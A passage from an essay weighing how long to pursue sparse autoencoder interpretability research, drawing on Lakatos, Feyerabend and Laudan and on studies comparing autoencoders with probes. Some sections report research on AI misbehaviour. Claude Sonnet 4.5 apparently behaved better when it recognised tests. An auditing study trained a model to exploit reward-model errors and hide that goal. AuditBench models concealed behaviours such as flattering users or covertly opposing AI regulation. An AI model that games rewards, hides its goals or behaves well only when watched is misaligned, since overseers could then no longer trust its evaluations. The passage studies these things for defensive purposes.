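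Some people, including Feyerabend, have suggested that Lakatos had a better answer but died before he could write it. The letters make this unlikely. Feyerabend sent Lakatos many drafts of the argument during the last six years of Lakatos's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos's surviving letters contain threats to take Feyerabend to pieces, but no developed counterargument.

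### Musgrave's rule for communities

Alan Musgrave, who had edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, tried to supply the missing answer in *Method or Madness?* (Musgrave, 1976) by applying the rule to the scientific community instead of the individual. He argued that a single scientist may stay with a degenerating programme, but the community should not put most of its effort there. Motterlini's fictional Lakatos similarly holds that the community should devote most, but not all, of its people and money to the programme that is progressing.

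This is an improvement because the rule forbids a field from keeping nearly everyone on a failing idea, but still lets a few people work on it. If the programme recovers, those people will know how it works.

The rule needs the extra premise that programmes which have done well recently are more likely than others to do well next. Lakatos knew he needed something like this. He had urged Popper to accept a "whiff" of inductivism, meaning a principle that links success in tests to nearness to the truth, and his own methodology would have to rest on the same principle. The principle is sensible, but it is a claim about the world, and a definition of progress can't establish it.

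Feyerabend's question also applies, in a milder form, to how quickly a field should move its researchers elsewhere. A field that moves most of them after one bad year will abandon many good ideas, and one that waits twenty years will waste careers. Musgrave's rule sets no pace, and it gives little guidance to a single laboratory that doesn't know what the others are planning. If every laboratory sees the same poor record and leaves, nobody remains to form the minority the rule was meant to protect.

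Musgrave himself does not regard the problem as solved. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos, revised in June 2026, he and Charles Pigden mention his attempt from fifty years earlier and still call it "an open problem".

### Laudan's rate of progress

The American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting an idea from pursuing it. According to *After Kuhn*, a set of lecture notes, he advised scientists in his book *Progress and Its Problems* to accept the theories that have solved the most problems, and to pursue the research tradition (his looser version of a research programme) that is currently solving them fastest. A physicist can therefore accept the mainstream theory while working full-time on a marginal one that is improving more quickly. This fits scientific practice, since scientists often start work on a new idea long before it has earned acceptance.

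Laudan's rule seems to avoid the dilemma, because a rate of progress is something people can estimate today without waiting for history's final verdict. But they have to measure the rate over some period. Suppose for simplicity that all problems count equally, and write the rate over the last $w$ years as

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{problems solved in the last } w \text{ years}}{w}$$

In an invented case, an old tradition has solved 40 problems in ten years, but only 2 of them in the last two years. A new tradition began two years ago and has solved 6. Over ten years, the old tradition averages 4 problems a year and the new one 0.6. Over the last two years, the averages are 1 and 3. The choice of $w$ therefore decides which tradition wins, so choosing it amounts to setting a time limit. For SAEs, a period ending in 2024 includes the first large dictionaries and the Golden Gate demonstration, while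 one covering only 2025 includes many comparisons that SAEs lost to simpler methods.

The wording of the rule causes further trouble. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, reports Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it progresses faster than any of its rivals. She criticised the suggestion, with special attention to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. Read literally, the rule gives a sufficient reason to join the fastest tradition, so people who stay with a slower one do not break it. A stricter version, under which only the fastest tradition is worth pursuing, would have ruled out work on the kinetic theory while it lagged behind its rival. So the rule either permits everyone to stay or rules out work on some traditions that would later recover, which is the choice Feyerabend had offered Lakatos.

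Laudan noticed that a theory can break away from the tradition where it arose and join another. In 1824 Sadi Carnot explained heat engines by treating heat as a fluid that does work as it falls from a hot place to a cold one, much as water drives a mill. Physicists later rejected the idea that heat is a fluid, but they absorbed Carnot's theory into the tradition that treats heat as the motion of particles. People who leave a programme therefore give up less than they may seem to, as long as somebody remembers what was good in it.

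### "Long enough" and "more time"

Critics sometimes say that SAEs have had long enough, but they have to explain why three years, or any other period, is enough. Past cases don't provide a standard figure, since Prout's hypothesis took about a century to recover and the environmental account of IQ differences took thirteen years.

SAEs have also recovered from one serious fault. Some latents stopped firing during training, but researchers found remedies, so these dead latents were not proof that the method was finished. The remedies made training more efficient, but SAEs still performed worse than linear probes, so this success is only weak evidence that the next repair will work.

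Supporters also can't justify continuing with SAEs just by saying that they need more time. Every failed method might recover with more time, so that possibility isn't a reason to prefer SAEs. If Bricken and colleagues had believed that a chance of recovery was enough reason to continue, they would have kept trying to build models without superposition and never turned to SAEs. Supporters therefore have to say which fault somebody intends to fix, why a fix looks possible, and what people could then do with SAEs that they can't do now.

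Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have agreed about every result and still made different choices, because no result established how long to wait. Their different choices therefore don't show that either of them misread the evidence.

### What a deadline can rest on

*After Kuhn* quotes a question that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised against Feyerabend's kind of freedom: "What do we do when the bridge has to be built?" Engineers have to choose a design by a certain day. They can admire the imagination of people still working on other designs, which may turn out to be better, but the engineers need one that works now.

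Feyerabend is still right that no deadline follows from a programme's record alone. Setting one also requires knowing when somebody needs a result, as Godfrey-Smith's question suggests. If a company needs a way to detect harmful requests to a model it will release in six months, a method that is certain to be excellent in five years is useless for that purpose. A university researcher who wants to know how networks represent concepts has no such deadline, and can reasonably be more patient with the same record.

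How much patience is reasonable also depends on the resources at stake. A student who tests a new way of training small SAEs on one computer risks a few months. A laboratory that trains a full set of dictionaries for each new model risks far more, and needs a better chance of success to justify it. The alternatives matter too, because the same people could be working on them. The case for patience is weaker when a promising rival programme is short of staff than when the rivals are poor.

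The record still counts once these things are considered. If repeated attempts to fix a fault have failed, most people will think the next attempt is less likely to work and will be willing to pay less for it. In doing so they make the assumption that Lakatos wanted from Popper, that the past is some guide to the future. A funder can make that assumption openly and still admit that a programme which loses its grant today may turn out to have been right.

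## Deciding what a failed test counts against

To judge a programme's record, we first have to decide what each failure was evidence against. As Lakatos's radio telescope example showed, a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the best case to study is the harmful-intent experiment that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025. The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted, and researchers disagreed about what it meant.

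### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever serve ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some practical task easier. The team chose to test them on recognising when a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful. People outside interpretability care about this task, success can be measured, and the team thought SAEs might have an advantage.

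The advantage was supposed to come from sparsity. An ordinary linear probe can put weight on every dimension of the model's activations, so it can pick up coincidences in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE latents has fewer chances to do this. If those latents match the concepts that make a request harmful, such as danger or violence, the probe should keep working when the style of the requests changes. The team therefore expected probes with few latents to do better out of distribution, even though it expected linear probes to win on data like the training data, because SAEs learn their latents without labels.

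The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and the team read its activations at layer 20, where probes were most reliable. The training requests came from one public collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions. To make classification harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are added text meant to make a model comply. It also put alarming text inside requests that asked only for a harmless operation on that text. A harmful request counted as harmful whether or not the model complied. The team used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used different disguises.

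The team scored each probe by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution.

Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training examples. The team then tried between 2 and 50 latents. With five or more, the probes came close to the linear probe, and with about 20 they could fit the training set. They were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but distinctly worse out of distribution, where the linear probe's performance barely dropped. Two ways of choosing the latents gave similar results.

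Smith and colleagues suspected that the fault lay in training their SAEs on general text rather than on conversations with the model. They used conversations to train new SAEs and to train the existing ones further. Each remedy closed roughly half the gap, and the best single latent now performed nearly as well as the linear probe in some cases. Further variations, such as resetting some of the latents or adding the harmful-intent prompts to the SAE's training data, made no clear difference.

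The team also ran a test that did not involve choosing latents. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared it with a probe trained on the activations themselves. The probe on the reconstruction scored less than 0.003 lower on familiar data. Out of distribution, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the ones that had extra training. For a probe that starts at 0.999, a drop of 0.048 means misranking about one pair of requests in twenty instead of one in a thousand. The SAEs had therefore lost information that the probe needed for unfamiliar requests.

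### Why the prediction may have failed

Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations and guessed that more than one was correct. The explanations matter to a funder because only some describe a fault that more work could repair.

Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. The linear probe could still succeed, because a probe can combine many separate signals into one useful direction. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) detected harmful requests in 12 small models by fitting a direction to 100 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests. In four of the models, Llorente-Saguer summarised one layer's activations in two ways, by the last token and by the highest values over all tokens. The resulting directions were 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless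 requests well. This is hard to explain if the model stores harmful intent as one concept along one direction.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and found that the probes' directions were nearly parallel, which suggests a single concept. But when they removed a probe's direction from the activations, a second probe trained on what was left was also accurate. They used only ten prompts for each kind of harm and took their harmless prompts from one collection, so the directions may be parallel partly because every probe learned to recognise that collection.

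A reader of Smith and colleagues' post suggested that the model's concept of "harmful" might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. An SAE could find the model's concept correctly and still score worse, because the test measures agreement with the labels. The reader proposed predicting something the model itself does, such as refusing a request, where the model's own concept should be more useful.

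If the model lacks the concept, further work on SAEs will not produce a latent for it, so the hope of a better detector is no reason for patience. The SAE may still describe the model accurately. Smith and colleagues nevertheless considered such an absence bad news, since concepts like harmful intent are the ones safety researchers want to find.

Patience is easier to defend if the model has the concept and the SAE missed it. The gain from training on conversations and the loss in the reconstruction both suggest this happened. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure using artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They tested classifiers on combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. A classifier using the true dictionary was right about 97% of the time, even with 10,000 concepts. The directions in the SAEs'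 dictionaries were substantially wrong. Neither more training data nor replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents helped much. An older dictionary-learning method beat linear probes by 92% to 83% with at most 500 concepts, but did worse than them with thousands.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues thus give supporters of SAEs a specific fault to work on, and evidence that a good dictionary would solve the problem. But they do not offer a method that works with as many concepts as a language model probably has. Their artificial data also contained a definite set of concepts that add together, and critics of SAEs doubt that real models are like that.

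Another possibility is that the concept is spread over many latents. SAEs are prone to feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept stays inactive when a latent for a more specific one activates. A few latents might then cover the disguises in the training set and miss others. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared 27 SAEs from eight language models. In all 27, putting the same request in a new context or format changed the active latents more than small edits to its words or punctuation did. They also trained safety classifiers on the latents of two models. The 20 latents picked for large, consistent responses accounted for 43% of the resulting change in one classifier and 56% in the other, so other latents accounted for a large part of it. Jailbreaks also put requests in new contexts or formats, and a probe with few latents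 could easily lose its signal when the context or format changes.

Whether this justifies patience depends on why the concept of harmful intent is spread across many latents. If the SAE's training objective splits it up, a better objective may keep it together. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the objective and seem to have reduced absorption substantially. But if harmful intent consists of many concepts, a probe needs many latents to detect it, losing the sparsity that was meant to stop it from fitting coincidences.

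Finally, the prediction may never have followed from the theory behind SAEs. The theory implies that latents match concepts, but a concept can match the labels in a dataset by coincidence. The question-mark latent was one of the best at separating harmless from harmful requests in the uncleaned data, so a probe restricted to one latent might well have chosen it. Smith and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

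This explanation weakens the evidence against SAEs, but it also removes one of the reasons to expect them to be useful, so it gives no positive case for continuing. It is also suspect when supporters think of it only after seeing the result. They can address that suspicion by naming a test in advance that SAEs should pass.

### How cleaning the data affected the comparison

Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, removed those differences, and then trained both the linear probe and the SAE probe on the cleaned data. The linear probe therefore benefited from the method it was being compared with, and they acknowledged that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs".

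Such differences can have a very large effect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on uncleaned public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. All the probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but one that scored 99.4% recognised none of the harmful requests in another collection. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of the prompts. Llorente-Saguer found that punctuation is nearly enough to tell harmful from harmless requests in two collections that Smith and colleagues also used, because all the harmful requests end in a full stop and most of the harmless ones do not.

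The linear probe's score of 0.999 therefore applies to one carefully cleaned dataset. Google DeepMind's own *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still describes handling changes in the data as a difficult problem for probes.

It is unclear how much credit the SAEs deserve for finding the faults in the data. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found the same faults by simpler means, given more time. They presumed that linear probes would have done worse on the uncleaned data, and a score on that data would have shown how much the cleaning helped. The cleaning also changed what the experiment could show, because probes with few latents were supposed to be better at ignoring coincidences, and the team had already removed the ones it could see.

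### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, discussed the result with Sam Marks of Anthropic on X. Nanda argued that the experiment tested two of the original hopes for SAEs, that they would find crisp concepts and that they would give a complete decomposition. He thought an SAE that did both should have performed better.

Marks disagreed because he thought that probes with few latents might fail this test even with a flawless SAE. In his view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers, namely that they generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts.

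Much of this disagreement comes down to one number. Let $G$ mean that the SAE has found the right concepts and $F$ that it fails the test. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(G \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(F \mid G)\,P(G) + P(F \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both start with 50% confidence in $G$ and agree that a bad SAE would fail the test 95% of the time. The first thinks a good SAE would fail 20% of the time, so the failure lowers their confidence in $G$ to 17%. The second thinks a good SAE would fail 80% of the time, so their confidence falls only to 46%. They can agree on every detail of the experiment and still draw very different conclusions, because they disagree about how often a good SAE would fail.

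Marks's objection does not apply to the measurement on reconstructions. An SAE with nothing missing would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe trained on its output would perform as well as one trained on the activations themselves. Probes trained on reconstructions from the team's SAEs scored 0.048 and 0.039 lower out of distribution. This is the experiment's clearest evidence against those SAEs, although it doesn't show whether their latents match the right concepts.

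Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Other attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many faults, and most of the few successes looked niche or contrived. His team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. But he thought SAEs had to be useful for tasks people care about, and that losing to linear probes at detecting harmful intent was "still a knock against SAEs". He would have been happy with a slightly worse score, but he thought a clear gap implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs were bad.

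Nanda's argument is a strong reason not to use these SAEs for detection, but it is weaker evidence that they found the wrong concepts. If harmful intent isn't a true concept, the lack of a latent for it isn't an error.

Marks also argued that when a method from outside interpretability beats SAEs, the result should almost always count against interpretability as a whole. He included linear probes among such methods when people use them only as classifiers, because nobody has to understand the direction the probe finds. If such a probe performs well on a task, then the task can be done without understanding the model.

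Marks drew different conclusions from two of his other examples. In an exercise at Anthropic, teams had to work out what was wrong with a model, and searching its training data by meaning was a good alternative to using SAEs. He took this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability was needed less often than he had thought. Other researchers found that linear probes could also expose coincidences in datasets, a task for which SAEs had seemed special. Using probes this way involves examining them, so he counted it as interpretability and mostly shifted the credit from SAEs to probes.

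His rule is a sensible guide to how often interpretability will be needed. But a single defeat for SAEs is weaker evidence against the whole field if some other use of human understanding would have won. Marks himself proposed a fairer test, in which people read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had tried something similar on short professional biographies. In their training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so an ordinary classifier learned to detect gender. When they switched off the parts of the model that seemed related to gender, the classifier learned to detect profession instead, even though the training data still included no male nurses.

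In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran a test close to the one Marks had proposed, but with principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) instead of SAE latents. A language model described 100 components and judged which would be useful on new data, and they trained a deception probe on the 19 best. On reports of insider trading, the probe's score rose from 0.706 to 0.881, while the best subset they found using the test data scored 0.929. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The study covers one model and one training set, but it suggests that human-readable descriptions can help a probe cope with new data. It is less encouraging for SAEs, because principal components take much less computation and don't require a trained dictionary.

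Nanda agreed that his team could have chosen its tasks substantially better, and asked for suggestions. Marks called the negative results valuable and accepted that poor reconstruction and blurry latents count against SAEs specifically. He also admitted that his biography result had become less impressive, because deleting gendered words from the text worked about as well.

Marks took up the request for better tasks in two essays. In *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he argues that interpretability needs practical tests because insights about networks can be illusions. Researchers used saliency maps to show which parts of an image mattered to a network, until others found that one technique gave equally convincing maps for a network with random weights. An insight is less likely to be an illusion if it lets people solve a problem, even a toy one, that rival methods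 cannot solve when given a fair chance.

*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* advises against working on problems that are easy to observe in a model's behaviour, because ordinary machine learning is already good at fixing them. Building accurate classifiers is one of its examples. It predicts that interpretability will help when the available data cannot separate the right answer from a wrong one. Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier can then succeed by recognising the hospital, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients.

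By this standard, the harmful-intent experiment was a poor choice, since the team had thousands of labelled examples and had cleaned them. But another participant in the discussion doubted that a lack of data would often be an obstacle if people put as much effort into collecting it as they put into interpretability. If that is right, there will be few tasks on which SAEs could pass a test that Marks considers fair, and the case for funding them will have to rest on discovery.

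### A procedure for reading a failed test

1. Write down the assumptions that connect the theory to the prediction, preferably before running the test, and decide which of them a failure would make you give up.
2. Ask whether a perfect version of the method would have passed. If it might have failed too, think less of the method for that particular job, but leave your opinion of the theory roughly where it was.
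3. Look for a further measurement on which the rival explanations disagree. For harmful intent, one could let people choose the latents, or try to predict the model's own refusals.
4. Check what help each method received, including labels and cleaned data.
5. Count the failure against a whole field only if the field's other methods would probably have failed at the same job.
6. Ask the supporters of a repair which score should rise once they have fixed the fault. If they fix it and the score stays the same, look for another explanation before paying for the next repair.

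## Comparing the record with simpler methods

The harmful-intent experiment covered one task on one model, which is too little evidence to decide the future of a research programme. By late 2026, researchers had also compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods for detecting other concepts, steering models, removing knowledge and finding hidden behaviour. SAEs usually did worse when the experimenters chose the concept in advance. They did better at finding things nobody had specified, although simpler methods often found the same things when researchers tried them.

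### Detecting concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of SAEs as detectors. The team trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the latents of its SAEs, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it cannot add information, and a probe on the activations should win when clean data is plentiful. The team therefore also tried harder conditions that might favour a few meaningful latents. They used as few as two training examples, made one class much rarer than the other, mislabelled some examples, or tested on data that differed in kind from the training data.

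An SAE probe will beat other methods on some of the 113 datasets by luck, so the team imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on each task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They added SAE probes to the practitioner's options and checked whether the score on fresh test data went up. With ample data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes made no meaningful difference when data were scarce or the classes were unequal in size. Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or the test data differ from them, so there the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probe did not help with wrong labels, and it often did worse on unfamiliar data.

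For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was broader than what it detected.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain this. When their SAE probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used every token, as Anthropic's had, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use every token, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving the SAE probes more text than the baselines.

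### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on both concept detection and steering. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, it took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. To score steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

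Difference-in-means builds a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small addition to the model's weights.

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5, perfect = 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
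| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering. Most methods that alter activations did badly, including some that used labelled data, and SAEs did better than the linear probe's direction. At detection, Wu and colleagues closed most of the SAEs' gap by using labelled examples to pick the latent. They attributed at least part of the SAEs' failure to the published descriptions of latents, many of which were evidently poor.

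Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up that suspicion in *Steering LLMs?*. They searched 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts, for latents whose firing matched a tag such as "baseball". They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum. On several forums, the scores were about as high as LoRA's in AxBench, though still below prompting. They had also filtered out latents with little influence on the model's output, but dropping this filter made only a modest difference. Latents that tracked a topic when the model read about it generally also made the model write about it, as the theory behind SAEs predicts.

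The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the comparison only partly supports this. Jørgensen and Hansen took the scores for LoRA and difference-in-means from AxBench, which had used other concepts. Prompting also scored higher when they reran it on the new tags, perhaps because the tags were simpler, so the other baselines might have improved too. They also tested only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, but an SAE may have no good latent for the particular concept someone needs to steer a model towards. Choosing latents this way also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

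A well-known earlier success has a similar limitation. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues described Gemma 2 latents that fire on names the model can recall facts about, and others that fire on names it cannot. Turning these latents up could make the chat model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. This taught researchers something about why models make things up. But the team found the latents by comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones, and anyone with those two lists could also compute a difference-in-means vector.

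### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of tests

Anthropic had a practical reason to steer a model when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. Alignment tests put a model in staged situations where it could misbehave, and count how often it does. Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment was 0%, but it sometimes remarked that a situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well, so the 0% was hard to interpret.

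Researchers at Anthropic looked for directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations that tracked awareness of being tested, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Measured misalignment rose to about 8%. That figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the situations were extreme and suppressing a direction can disturb a model in unintended ways. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with SAE latents "controlled damage". But the rise is good evidence that the clean score depended partly on the model recognising the tests, which nobody could have learned from the original results.

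The researchers tried directions from SAE latents and a simple steering vector, made by contrasting prompts that resemble tests with prompts that do not. The simple vector did at least as well. Few uses of interpretability have mattered as much to the assessment of a released model, and a laboratory without SAEs could have done the same with the simple vector. The researchers had the advantage of knowing what they wanted to suppress. The model's written output had included suspicions that it was being tested, so they could easily produce contrasting prompts.

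### Removing knowledge

Developers may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge without losing anything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, because it could get a single ordering right by guessing. For the first of their two small Gemma models, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

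Setting a relevant latent to zero did nothing, so the team had to force it to a negative value whenever it would have fired. In one example, they used a latent that fires on text about evolution and natural selection, and asked the model a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability when the latent was set to zero, but gave a wrong answer just as confidently when it was set to about −20. The negative value had hardly any effect on general text.

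Farrell and colleagues then used many latents to remove many topics, and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights in three layers. Both methods could remove a similar amount of knowledge, but the SAE method did more harm to unrelated multiple-choice answers and less harm to the prediction of ordinary text. They concluded that SAEs could not succeed at this task without a large change to either their training or the way of intervening.

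They also replaced each latent's direction with a random one, while still using the original latent to decide when to intervene. In one of the two models, this removed knowledge as well as the original direction did. The SAE had served as a detector that triggered a disruption in that model, and the direction it had learned for the concept contributed little.

### Known features and random dictionaries

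An SAE that loses to another method at a task may still have found the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether SAEs find the right concepts, using data whose features they had invented. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct level of sparsity.

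In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, the TopK kind that Gao and colleagues had used on GPT-4, recovered 43%. People who quote only the 9% leave out this best result. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

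Even TopK missed most of the features in the realistic version, and nearly all the ones it missed were rare. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to find unknown dangers, since a dangerous computation may rarely be active.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the activations of real models and compared them with versions in which random numbers replaced part of what an SAE normally learns. Normal SAEs scored 0.90 and the random baselines 0.87 on a measure of how well descriptions of latents predict when the latents fire. When a probe could use only one latent, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69. On a test of editing facts, such as which country Paris is in, the scores were 0.72 and 0.73.

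The closest of these baselines was not entirely random. In that version, training could move each direction $d$ in the dictionary away from its random starting point $r$, but only until the cosine of the angle between them fell to 0.8. At that limit,

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where all the vectors have length 1 and $u$ is a direction at right angles to $r$ that training can choose freely. This leaves $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the squared length for learning. When the team froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one kind of SAE, and editing became clearly worse. But even frozen directions sometimes matched a normal SAE at single-latent probing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a given concept by chance.

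So latents that people can easily describe are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023 and 2024. They remain useful for exploring a model, but they do not establish that SAE training found the concepts the model itself uses. That claim needs the most support if SAEs are to count as a progressive research programme.

### Searching for unknowns

The case for using SAEs for discovery starts from the observation that they lost to simpler methods mostly on tasks where researchers had named the concept beforehand. *Position* distinguishes acting on known concepts, such as detecting sarcasm or steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge, from discovering unknown ones. It calls a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot say in advance that it will answer the question, even if the concept is familiar.

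The main example in *Position* is a method for generating hypotheses about text, such as what makes some headlines attract more readers than others. Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts, and selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement. A language model then described each of those latents, and each description became a hypothesis. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of word sequences, asking a language model for ideas, or selecting from the embeddings directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is also a co-author of *Position*, so the strongest evidence for the distinction comes partly from its proponents.

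An imperfect tool might suit discovery because researchers can check its results without it. If an SAE latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, the researcher can test this by labelling the headlines directly and counting. It then doesn't matter that the latent missed a third of the relevant headlines, although each miss would be an error if the latent were used as a detector.

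Finding flaws in datasets works the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 examples, the majority classification differed from the label in 25% of cases. In another dataset, which mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT, a latent that fired mainly on full stops separated the two quite well, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

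The team later found that logistic regression exposed both flaws. It picked out the same kind of mislabelled sentence in CoLA, and the other classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The SAE's one remaining advantage was on the CoLA examples with wrong labels, where the single latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression, which had learned from those labels.

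### Auditing models with a hidden goal

The best-known success for SAEs in safety research is the Anthropic auditing game that Marks had mentioned to Nanda. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five without further training. It had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, and the team also trained it to hide that goal.

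Four other teams, who knew none of this, tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The fastest team searched for SAE latents that were highly active on the incriminating documents.

In a follow-up study in the same paper, Marks and colleagues found that searching the training data by meaning, using embeddings instead of an SAE, could have replicated the fastest team's solution. They also found other ways of using SAEs that did better than this search. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background, so the game cannot rank the methods reliably, and Marks and colleagues warn against using it that way. The training data also stated the hidden goal explicitly, which may have made the search unrealistically easy.

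A group that included Marks and Treutlein later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. According to *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, simple methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover its goal. Access to the model's internals or training data can therefore be useful.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues published a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, in March 2026. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly opposing the regulation of AI, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with a different tool each time, and could finish with up to ten guesses. When the agent could only talk to the model, it found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% by using a second language model to write many varied prompts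 and collecting the replies, without looking inside the model.

SAEs helped the agent less, though they were decisive in one case, a model that argued subtly against AI regulation. In some versions of this model, the agent never found the behaviour through conversation alone. When given a list of the latents most active on 50 ordinary prompts, it saw several about AI governance and regulatory frameworks, guessed the behaviour and confirmed it with further questions. In other cases, the lists contained so many latents that the agent could not tell which ones mattered. Some of the poor result may therefore be due to the agent, and a human expert might do better with the same lists.

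### Whether the discovery pattern holds

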